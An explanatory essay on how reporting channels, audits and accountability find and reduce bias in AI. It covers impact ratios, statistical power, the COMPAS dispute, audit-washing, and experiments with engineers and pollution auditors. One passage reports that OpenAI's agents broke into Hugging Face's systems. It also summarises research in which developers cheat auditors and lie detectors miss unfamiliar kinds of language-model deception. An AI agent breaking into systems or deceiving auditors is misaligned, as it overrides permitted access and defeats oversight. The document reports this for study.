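# Reporting, auditing and accountability as ways to find and stop bias in AI

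## Bias in AI and the ways organisations look for it

An AI system is biased if it systematically treats or describes some groups of people differently from others, or works better for some groups than others, in ways the task cannot justify. A loan model is meant to turn down people who would not repay, but it is biased if, among people who would have repaid, it turns down women more often than men.

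Employers, banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use AI systems to sort people, and a wrong decision can do serious damage. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists documented harms that include wrongful denials of welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages, and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. The developer, which builds the system and can usually change it, often shares responsibility with the deployer, which uses it on people and usually holds the records of what happened to them.

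Organisations try to catch bias by letting staff report concerns, auditing their data and systems, and holding someone accountable for the results. How well these methods work depends partly on where the bias came from.

### Where bias comes from

Bias can enter through training data, the past examples from which a model learns. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. According to Reuters, the tool had learned from ten years of applications to the company, most of them from men. A model trained on such data tends to treat whatever is common in men's applications as a sign of a good candidate. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), makes a more general criticism in the opinion piece *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital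 Age*. She writes that the data behind automated hiring tools does not sufficiently reflect all workers, so the tools can shut out qualified people. The piece does not measure how often this happens.

The developer's choice of what to predict can also create bias, even when the data contains no mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case in 2019. US hospitals were using an algorithm to pick the sickest patients for extra care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients got lower scores than their illness warranted. This made the selection unfair even if the cost predictions were accurate.

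Bias can also come from the way people use a system. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In both groups 60 people score above 50, but 20 people in group A score above 80 and only 10 in group B do. An employer who interviews everyone above 50 interviews equal numbers from each group. Another employer uses the same scores but interviews only those above 80, and so interviews twice as many people from group A as from group B. *Code & conduct* (2024), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns more generally that a system may look fair in laboratory tests and still produce discrimination once people use it in a particular setting.

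Inspecting the training data has a fair chance of revealing a problem like Amazon's. It would reveal the hospital problem only if the inspector thought to ask what the developers had chosen to predict, and it would not reveal the cut-off problem.

### Measuring a difference in selection

To look for bias in hiring, organisations usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, such as an interview. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

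Say an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the impact ratio for the second group is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, puts the line for concern at 0.80, so this result calls for scrutiny. The employer would have reached the line by selecting 48 people from the second group. (The employer with the cut-off at 80 does worse, with a ratio of 0.50.)

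The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the EEOC's 2024 text of the Guidelines, enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a difference large enough to raise a question of discrimination, and will generally not regard a higher ratio that way. There are exceptions in both directions. If an employer selects 3 of 5 people from one group and 2 of 5 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more selection from the second group would have made it 1.0, and the Guidelines allow for such small numbers. With 50,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60% and 51%, the ratio is 0.85, which is above the line. But 4,500 fewer people from the second group were selected, and a significance test would rule out chance as a plausible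 explanation, so the Guidelines also allow this to be treated as adverse impact.

A low ratio does not prove that the employer discriminated. The employer can respond with a validity study showing that the tool predicts or measures job performance. The study has to fit the way the employer uses the tool, because evidence good enough to support a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking applicants by score.

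A high ratio can also mislead. Under what the Guidelines call the "bottom line", agencies look first at the whole selection process and usually don't examine its parts if the overall result shows no adverse impact. If the 60 and 42 people above had only passed an AI screen, and managers then hired 20 from each group, the overall ratio would be 1.0 and agencies would not ordinarily examine the screen. The ratio also measures selections, not mistakes, and can conflict with other measures of fairness.

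The rule's legal status in the United States has become uncertain. In May 2023 the EEOC issued *Title VII and AI*, on how existing law may apply to the adverse impact of AI selection tools. But the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, calls the Guidelines unconstitutional, on the grounds that they allow liability for unequal results whatever the employer's likely intent and so push employers to decide by race. It also describes the Guidelines as still in effect. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC has put their rescission on its regulatory agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate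 the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, or end private and state-law claims. Auditors can also keep using the rule's arithmetic without any agency's approval.

### Reporting channels, audits and accountability

An internal reporting channel, such as a hotline or a review board, lets staff raise concerns within their organisation. An engineer might report before release that the test data includes almost no older applicants, or a recruiter might report months later that the shortlists look odd. Someone then has to log the concern, judge whether it deserves investigation and pass it to a person who can act. Anyone who reports suspected wrongdoing through such a channel or to an outside body is a whistleblower. Channels can bring in knowledge that no test would produce, but they depend on what staff notice and are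 willing to say, and the reports do not measure bias.

An audit is a more systematic method, in which an auditor evaluates a system against specific criteria and reports the findings to the organisation, the public or a regulator. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, traces the idea to studies of discrimination. In these studies, two testers who differ only in one trait, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them over many such visits. To audit software, an auditor may read the code, test it with simulated users or analyse records of past decisions.

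Who the auditor works for matters a good deal. In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or uses the system audits it, as Amazon did. Internal auditors have close access to the system, but their employers rarely publish what they find. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires an outsider. HireVue, which sells candidate screening, hired the consultancy ORCAA. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a confidentiality agreement. Third-party auditors have no contract with the organisation. The news outlet ProPublica did a third-party audit in 2016 when it analysed scores that courts used to predict reoffending. It found that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants. Laws and marketing material often use "third-party" for any outsider. New York City's law on hiring tools,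 for instance, requires an "independent" audit that the employer commissions.

These examples come from the 2022 field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which also gives one of the fuller accounts of the obstacles auditors report. The researchers identified 438 people and 189 organisations connected with AI auditing, interviewed leaders in the field and collected 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. The obstacles auditors ranked highest were organisations' refusal to be audited and the cost of audits. Several interviewees attributed the refusals to fear of legal consequences. A company that has never looked for discrimination can say it did not know of any, but a written finding removes that defence. The same fear presumably applies to internal reports.

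Organisations that agreed to an audit did not always act on the findings. Of 43 auditors, 28 had no commitment from the organisation to fix what they found within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before release. Four in five had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. No internal auditor reported lacking data or technical access, but 58% of commissioned auditors and half of third-party auditors did. About three-quarters of auditors checked the quality of training data, but only 24% looked at whether whistleblowers had adequate protection.

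These figures are rough. The survey reached 16 commissioned auditors and 11 third-party auditors, so one or two people can noticeably change the percentage for either group. Most respondents worked in the United States, and they were describing their own frustrations. Still, it is hard to attribute 28 of 43 to a few unlucky engagements.

The main thing those auditors lacked was accountability in the strict sense. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition applies easily to companies. A company that posts its audit results on a website is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it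 about them and its answers may have consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, and they may come from somewhere other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and suggest a remedy but usually has to leave enforcement to parliament.

People also use the word "accountability" as praise. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability "as a virtue", as opposed to accountability as a mechanism, and only the mechanism gives anyone power over the actor. Kun suggests that for AI the forum could be a manager reviewing the developers' work, a regulator, a campaign group that publicises an audit, or voters judging politicians on their AI policies. Kun adds a stage that discussions of accountability usually leave out, in which the system itself changes.

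### From a biased system to reduced harm

Several things have to happen, in order, before finding a bias does anyone any good:

1. Someone gets access to the system, its training data or the records of its decisions.
2. That person detects the bias.
3. They report it.
4. A person with authority decides what to do.
5. The developer or deployer changes the system, or stops using it.
6. A later test confirms that the change worked.

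If any step fails, the process stops. If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, only about 26% of biases would make it to the end (0.8⁶). The 80% is invented for illustration, but it shows how practices that each work fairly well can together produce a poor result. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls audits necessary but not sufficient for much the same reason, since developers do not always act on the results.

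Even the last step can make a change look better than it is. The employer in the earlier example selected 60 people from one group and 42 from the other, a ratio of 0.70. If a change to the system brings the figures to 58 and 52, the ratio rises to 0.90 and ten more people from the second group get through. If the employer instead becomes stricter with the first group and selects 45 and 42, the ratio rises to 0.93, but nobody in the second group has gained anything. An organisation therefore needs separate evidence that it has found a bias, fixed it and left people better off.

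Most studies observe only some of these steps, largely because different people hold the evidence for each. A researcher who gives volunteers a biased dataset can count how many of them spot the problem, but the experiment includes no company that could act on it. An outsider who tests a live system twice can see that it changed, but not who decided to change it or why. Hotline records show reports and sometimes decisions, but not how the system treated people before and after. Internal auditors are best placed to follow a case from start to finish, but they seldom publish. A high detection rate in an experiment is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the whole sequence could succeed under similar conditions.

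## What an audit can and cannot show in principle

Even a competent auditor can miss a bias. The sample may be too small, the system may look fair on the measure the auditor chose, or the organisation may hold back the records that would reveal the problem. An auditor may also have a financial reason not to look closely.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an AI screen passes 50% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. The impact ratio is 0.80, exactly on the four-fifths line. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, auditors can use the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

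z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the overall selection rate (0.45 if the groups are the same size). By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 5% of the time.

With 50 people in each group, the denominator is √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.04), or about 0.0995, so z is about 1.0. With 500 in each group, the denominator falls to about 0.0315 and z rises to about 3.2. The difference between the two groups' rates is the same in both cases, but the result is significant only in the larger audit.

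The smaller audit has not shown that the screen is fair, either. Its data are compatible with a true gap of up to 29 percentage points in group A's favour, or 9 points in group B's. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that an organisation hoping to conclude that its model is fair could reverse the test by assuming that the gap is unacceptably large and looking for evidence against that. An audit of 100 people would seldom provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

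Singh and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the sample size in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 50% and 40%, an auditor needs about 385 people per group. With 50 per group, the chance is about 17%. Halving the gap to five points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 1,560 per group. Comparing error rates can take even more data, because each rate covers only some of the people. For example, an auditor measuring how often a lender turns down people who would have repaid can use only the people who would have repaid. In the tutorial's example, a model that predicts income, comparing rates of this kind took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

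*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports a similar problem with comparing how well a model ranks people in different groups. It measures this with AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Even with 500 people per group, the chance of detecting a difference reached 80% only when the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more, and unequal group sizes made detection harder. Small minorities are therefore the hardest groups to check. If 50 of an employer's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority group, comparing their 40% selection rate with 50% for everyone else gives a z of only about 1.4.

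Very large samples can make even a small gap statistically significant. With 50,000 people per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% also give a z of about 3.2, although the impact ratio is 0.98. An auditor therefore needs to report both the size of a gap and its statistical certainty.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

More data would not have settled the dispute over the court scores that ProPublica audited in 2016. They come from COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the audit worked. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept the people whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to court records and counted who had a new arrest within two years. They treated scores of 5 and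 above as "higher risk". For the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the final comparison, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

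ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company pointed to the last row, where a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. It regarded the unequal error rates as a natural result of fairly scoring two groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica replied that this was the view of a judge using the scores, but a defendant the program had wrongly labelled would see it differently.

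Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict whenever base rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect. If p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then for any group:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

As an example of the equation, suppose 1,000 defendants have a base rate of 50%, and the program has a predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3. Of the 500 who will reoffend, the program flags 350. Those 350 are 70% of everyone flagged, so the program flags 500 people in total, 150 of them wrongly. Those 150 people are 30% of the 500 who will not reoffend.

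In another group of 1,000, the base rate is 30% and the other two figures are the same. The program flags 210 of the 300 people who will reoffend and 90 of the 700 who will not, or 300 people in total. Its false positive rate for this group is therefore 13%. One group's false positive rate is more than twice the other's, although the predictive value and the false negative rate are the same for both. A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but then the predictive values or the false negative rates would have to differ.

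In Broward County, the difference in reoffending rates would by itself have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but 52% of white ones.

Whether such a gap matters depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova works out the effect of a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty. If the penalty were 30 days longer, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about six days more on average than white defendants who would not. If a high rating brought help instead of punishment, the same gap would have a different meaning. An auditor can calculate these figures, but choosing between them requires judging which mistakes are worse.

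The base rates may also be unreliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset overstated reoffending, putting the overall rate at 45.1% when the correct figure was 36.2%. The error affected the predictive values but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A harder problem is that the records show arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is itself the result of bias, and no calculation on the arrest records will reveal it.

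### Outputs, records and the inside of a system

An auditor with "black-box" access can submit cases to a system and see its answers, but nothing else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum access needed for an informative audit. The auditor gets evidence about the actual system, can repeat a test as often as necessary and doesn't need to understand how the model works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than this minimum, which is consistent with the first paper's claim.

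The hospital algorithm that predicted costs shows the difference. An outsider who submitted pairs of invented patients with identical histories might have found identical scores and no sign of bias. An auditor with patients' medical records could have found the bias, but could not have explained it without learning what the model predicted.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors to compare these resources. They varied each auditor's number of queries, its size, and its access to the internals of the model it was auditing.

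In one task, the simulated auditors estimated the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions. The researchers built 1,650 simple models and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smaller auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the main obstacle is again sample size.

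The result was very different in a second task, where the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to another, similar-looking case. Auditors who saw only the model's decisions did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.50), no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average AUC to about 0.69, which is still far from dependable.

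These were toy models with five inputs each, and the simulated auditors had trained on more than a thousand similar models for which they knew the right answers. Real auditors have no such training set. In a third task, on detecting lies by language models, auditors with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor may therefore catch only the kinds of deception it expects. The cheating task also assumes that the developer knows which queries come from an auditor. An outsider can avoid that problem by posing as an ordinary customer, at least where the service is open to the public.

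In practice, the organisation being audited often sets the terms. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not already public. An auditor looking for bias would struggle under the same conditions, though this case did not involve bias.

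### Who pays the auditor

A company that commissions an audit usually chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants more work has a reason to keep the company happy. The auditor can do this without falsifying figures, because measures of fairness conflict and the auditor can report only those on which the system does well. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) makes this argument and adds that the report protects the company, which can show it to a court or regulator as proof of diligence.

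The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance that a company is following laws or norms. In one example, from privacy, Google submitted an outside assessment under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against Google's services during the period it covered.

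Paid auditors are not always lenient, however. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report in 2020 described some of its decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". The weak point came after the audit, when the company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them, and nothing obliged it to adopt any.

An audit could offer legal protection and still raise the fear of liability that auditors reported to Costanza-Chock and colleagues. A company that expects a good result has reason to commission and publish an audit, while a company that expects a bad result has reason to avoid it. Published audits would then make AI systems seem fairer than they are, even if every auditor were honest.

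Most of the hard evidence that payment affects auditors comes from outside AI, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects it. In a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them. Car owners were less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their vehicles, and stations that also sold other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before.

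The evidence for rotating auditors to limit that familiarity is mixed, because auditors also learn a firm's systems over time. The evidence for training is stronger. Food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Publishing results has helped in some industries but not others.

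Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or central fund, not the audited company, should choose or pay AI auditors. They also propose an oversight board, accreditation for auditors, and a register of results so that companies cannot hide them. They see auditors' lack of access as the biggest weakness of AI auditing. Every audit scheme they surveyed in other industries gives auditors some access to confidential information. By contrast, the HireVue audit covered the documentation for one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models.

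Their survey is selective, as they acknowledge, and the comparison with AI is imperfect. A car inspector can measure emissions with a machine and check them against a legal limit, but even an AI auditor with no financial conflict would still have to decide which measure of fairness to use.

### The case for auditing from the inside

Internal auditors give up independence but gain access. They can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model, and they can do it before the system affects anyone. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them then at Google, designed a procedure to make use of this position. It has five stages:

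1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, whom it might harm and which principles the company has promised to follow.
2. **Mapping.** They record who is responsible for each part, interview staff and start a list of ways the product could fail. The technique is common in aerospace.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather a "datasheet" describing the training data and a "model card" describing how the model performs for different groups. If these don't exist, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them.
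4. **Testing.** They try inputs that seem likely to cause failures, compare results across groups, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree a repair plan with the engineers. Managers then decide whether to launch, and the auditors keep a file from which others can reconstruct the decisions.

The paper follows two invented clients through these stages. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the mapping stage the auditors realise that it may fail autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and the datasheet shows that 78% of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger. The company could train a new version on more varied photos and leave the automatic trigger off unless customers switch it on. The other client wants a tool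 to screen families for child abuse, whose errors may break up a family or leave a child in danger. This audit might lead the company to cancel the project before launch, which an outsider testing the finished product could not do.

The paper offers no evidence that the procedure works in a real company. It also leaves open how close to equal a model's performance must be across groups before the auditors should accept it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They note that internal audits have a good record in aviation, food and medicine, but are only one part of a wider system of checks in those industries.

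### Which audits had consequences

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after audits. They reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, government bodies and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to changes in a system, a policy or the law.

Journalists' audits had the most impressive results. Work by the news outlets ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing, and to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and their lawyers also did well. The British legal group Foxglove helped to stop an algorithm that graded school-leavers and another that sorted visa applications. The effects of academic audits were often unclear. About a third of those that examined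 particular products, models or algorithms mentioned "bias" in their abstracts, but only 14% mentioned "accountability".

The reviewers attributed the difference mainly to what auditors did besides measuring. Audits tended to have more effect when they named a particular company or system, made specific demands, reached the press or regulators, and involved the people affected. Whether the auditor was an insider or an outsider, and whether the audit came before or after release, seemed to matter less. For example, HireVue announced that it would drop facial analysis from its hiring tools, but only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the FTC.

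This evidence has a serious weakness, because the reviewers chose prominent organisations outside academia, and those organisations are prominent partly because their audits had results. The reviewers also defined impact generously, including media coverage of a neglected harm. Internal and commissioned audits probably look worse than they are, since most remain confidential. If an internal auditor found a biased model and persuaded the engineers to fix it before launch, the reviewers would have found no evidence of it.

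## Experiments on developers, decision makers and auditors

Birhane and colleagues could see that some audits came before a change, but not whether the change would have happened anyway. A randomised experiment deals with this problem because researchers choose at random who gets, say, a warning about bias or a stricter auditor, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If the groups then behave very differently, the warning or the auditor is probably the reason. One experiment followed engineers as they built predictive models, and another changed the rules for auditors of polluting factories. Both tested things that AI audits and internal reporting channels depend on, but neither tested such an audit or channel directly.

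### Engineers with biased data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths test scores from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers trained their models on results from an international survey of adult skills, then applied them to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions. The researchers had these people's real test scores, so they could measure the errors. They also had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

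Most of the engineers were students in a machine-learning course at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. Of these students, 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. Another 60 engineers were freelancers hired online.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received training data with a realistic flaw. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call it a "dataset of convenience" in their publicly registered plan, *Biased Programmers?*, because it was made up of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths. Such data can bias a model even if the engineer makes no mistake in the code. Suppose that men and women both average 250 points on a test, but the sample leaves out many of the best-scoring women, so the women in it average 230. A model that fits the sample perfectly will predict about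 20 points too few for the typical woman outside it.

| What the engineers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flawed data only (control group) | Biased predictions |
| Representative data | Less bias, and more hours of work on the model |
| Flawed data and a reminder that bias was possible | Better accuracy, but mainly through less scatter, not less bias |
| Flawed data, the reminder and a short technical guide | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and ended up with worse models than the reminder alone produced |

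Bad data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of good data came from engineers working harder when they had it. These engineers also responded more to incentives, which the researchers varied at random within each group. Students, for example, faced one of two pass marks and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good, so engineers have more reason to work longer. If so, an employer who pays a bonus for accuracy but supplies flawed data will get less for the money.

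The reminder made predictions more accurate without making them much less biased. This is possible because accuracy also depends on how widely the predictions vary. In an invented example, three engineers predict the score of a woman who gets 250. Without a reminder they predict 210, 230 and 250, and with one they predict 225, 230 and 235. Both sets average 230, so the bias is 20 points either way, but the average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, falls from 667 to 417. A company could therefore train its staff about bias, see accuracy improve and wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

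The technical guide explained, without jargon, how to correct for a skewed sample. One way is to count under-represented people more heavily. If a sample contains only a quarter of the high-scoring women it should, the engineer can count each of them four times. (If it contains none, this will not help.) Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but the researchers randomised who received the guide, not who understood it. The engineers who understood it may have been more skilled, and might have built less biased models anyway. The experiment gives better evidence about the effect of giving everyone such a guide, which was disappointing.

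The researchers also checked whether some kinds of engineer wrote less biased code. They found no evidence that this was true of women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. They could not assign these traits at random, and the comparison was weak for some groups. Only about 5% of the engineers, or around 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the study could have missed a large difference for them.

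Mixed teams had a different advantage. Averaging a man's model with a woman's improved performance more than averaging two men's, because two men's prediction errors tended to be similar. If two models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of r, averaging the models gives errors with (1 + r) ÷ 2 times that variance. With a correlation of 0.8 that is 90% of the original variance, and with 0.4 it is 70%. But averaging cannot remove an error that both models share, such as the 20 points that the flawed sample takes off women's scores.

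The experiment supports checking training data before developers build a model, and it suggests that a general warning is a poor substitute. It is hard to say how much a warning helps, because the researchers' four-page summary gives the direction of most effects but not their size. A warning is also weaker than an audit finding. An auditor could tell the engineers that their model underrates women by 20 points and test it again after they changed it. No group in the experiment got that kind of feedback, and no engineer could respond to the warning by collecting better data, as a company could. The experiment also looked at only one source of bias. Representative data would not have fixed the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

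Developers may also be less likely to look for a mistake when the result matches what they expected. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a coding task, randomised so that a simple mistake would lead to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

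That task did not involve bias in AI, but the same habit would make stereotyped predictions hard to catch. A team that expects a model to rank men above women for an engineering job may see nothing to investigate when it does, but may recheck the code if the model ranks women higher. Requiring the same comparison between groups for every model, whatever its results, would help counter this.

### Auditors with a reason to tell the truth

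An auditor may find a problem and still not report it, especially if the client is paying. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat's industrial plants with high pollution potential must send the state regulator an audit every year. The paper calls these "third-party" audits, but they were commissioned audits because the plants chose and paid the auditors.

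Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
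- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements. These visits are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

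Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, which the auditors there had not expected. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of the plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. This suggests that the cluster in the auditors' reports was not mainly due to plants spending just enough on equipment to comply.

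Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in 29% of readings. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

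About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

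A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old rules and less than three percentage points higher under the new ones, a difference that could also be due to chance.

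The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take tough action against them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

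The experiment tested the four rules as a package, so it cannot show that any one of them, such as paying auditors from a central fund, would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors could simply have pocketed a higher fee if nobody had checked their work. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this compares two periods rather than randomly assigned groups.

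The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The state seems to have found the results persuasive, since its regulator began using software in 2015 to assign auditors at random, according to J-PAL. The effect may not last, because the people doing the back-checks could in time start colluding with the auditors.

This evidence is unusually complete because it covers each step from false reports to a reduction in harm. A regulator could use much of the same design for AI. It could assign auditors to employers, pay the auditors from a levy and have a second auditor recalculate some of the impact ratios from the same hiring records. The second auditor would notice if the first had reported a ratio of 0.85 when the records gave 0.70.

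A back-check would not catch an auditor who chose a flattering measure and calculated it correctly. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, but an AI regulator would first have to decide which measures of fairness to require. The typical back-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, and a developer could change its model in that time, so the regulator would also need to keep a copy of the system the first auditor tested.

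The results also suggest that honest audits will do little if bad findings have no consequences. Some companies might also never submit an audit. Around 30% of the plants in Gujarat submitted none in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. Some of these plants had closed or did not consider themselves covered, but others chose to risk not submitting one.

### Making people answer for their decisions

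A person often makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on whether having to justify decisions makes people more careful, and found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it stronger. People who expect to answer for their accuracy tend to weigh information more carefully and to be more willing to change their minds.

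Accountability can do harm when people know what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to answer to others could lead them to stress what those people would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

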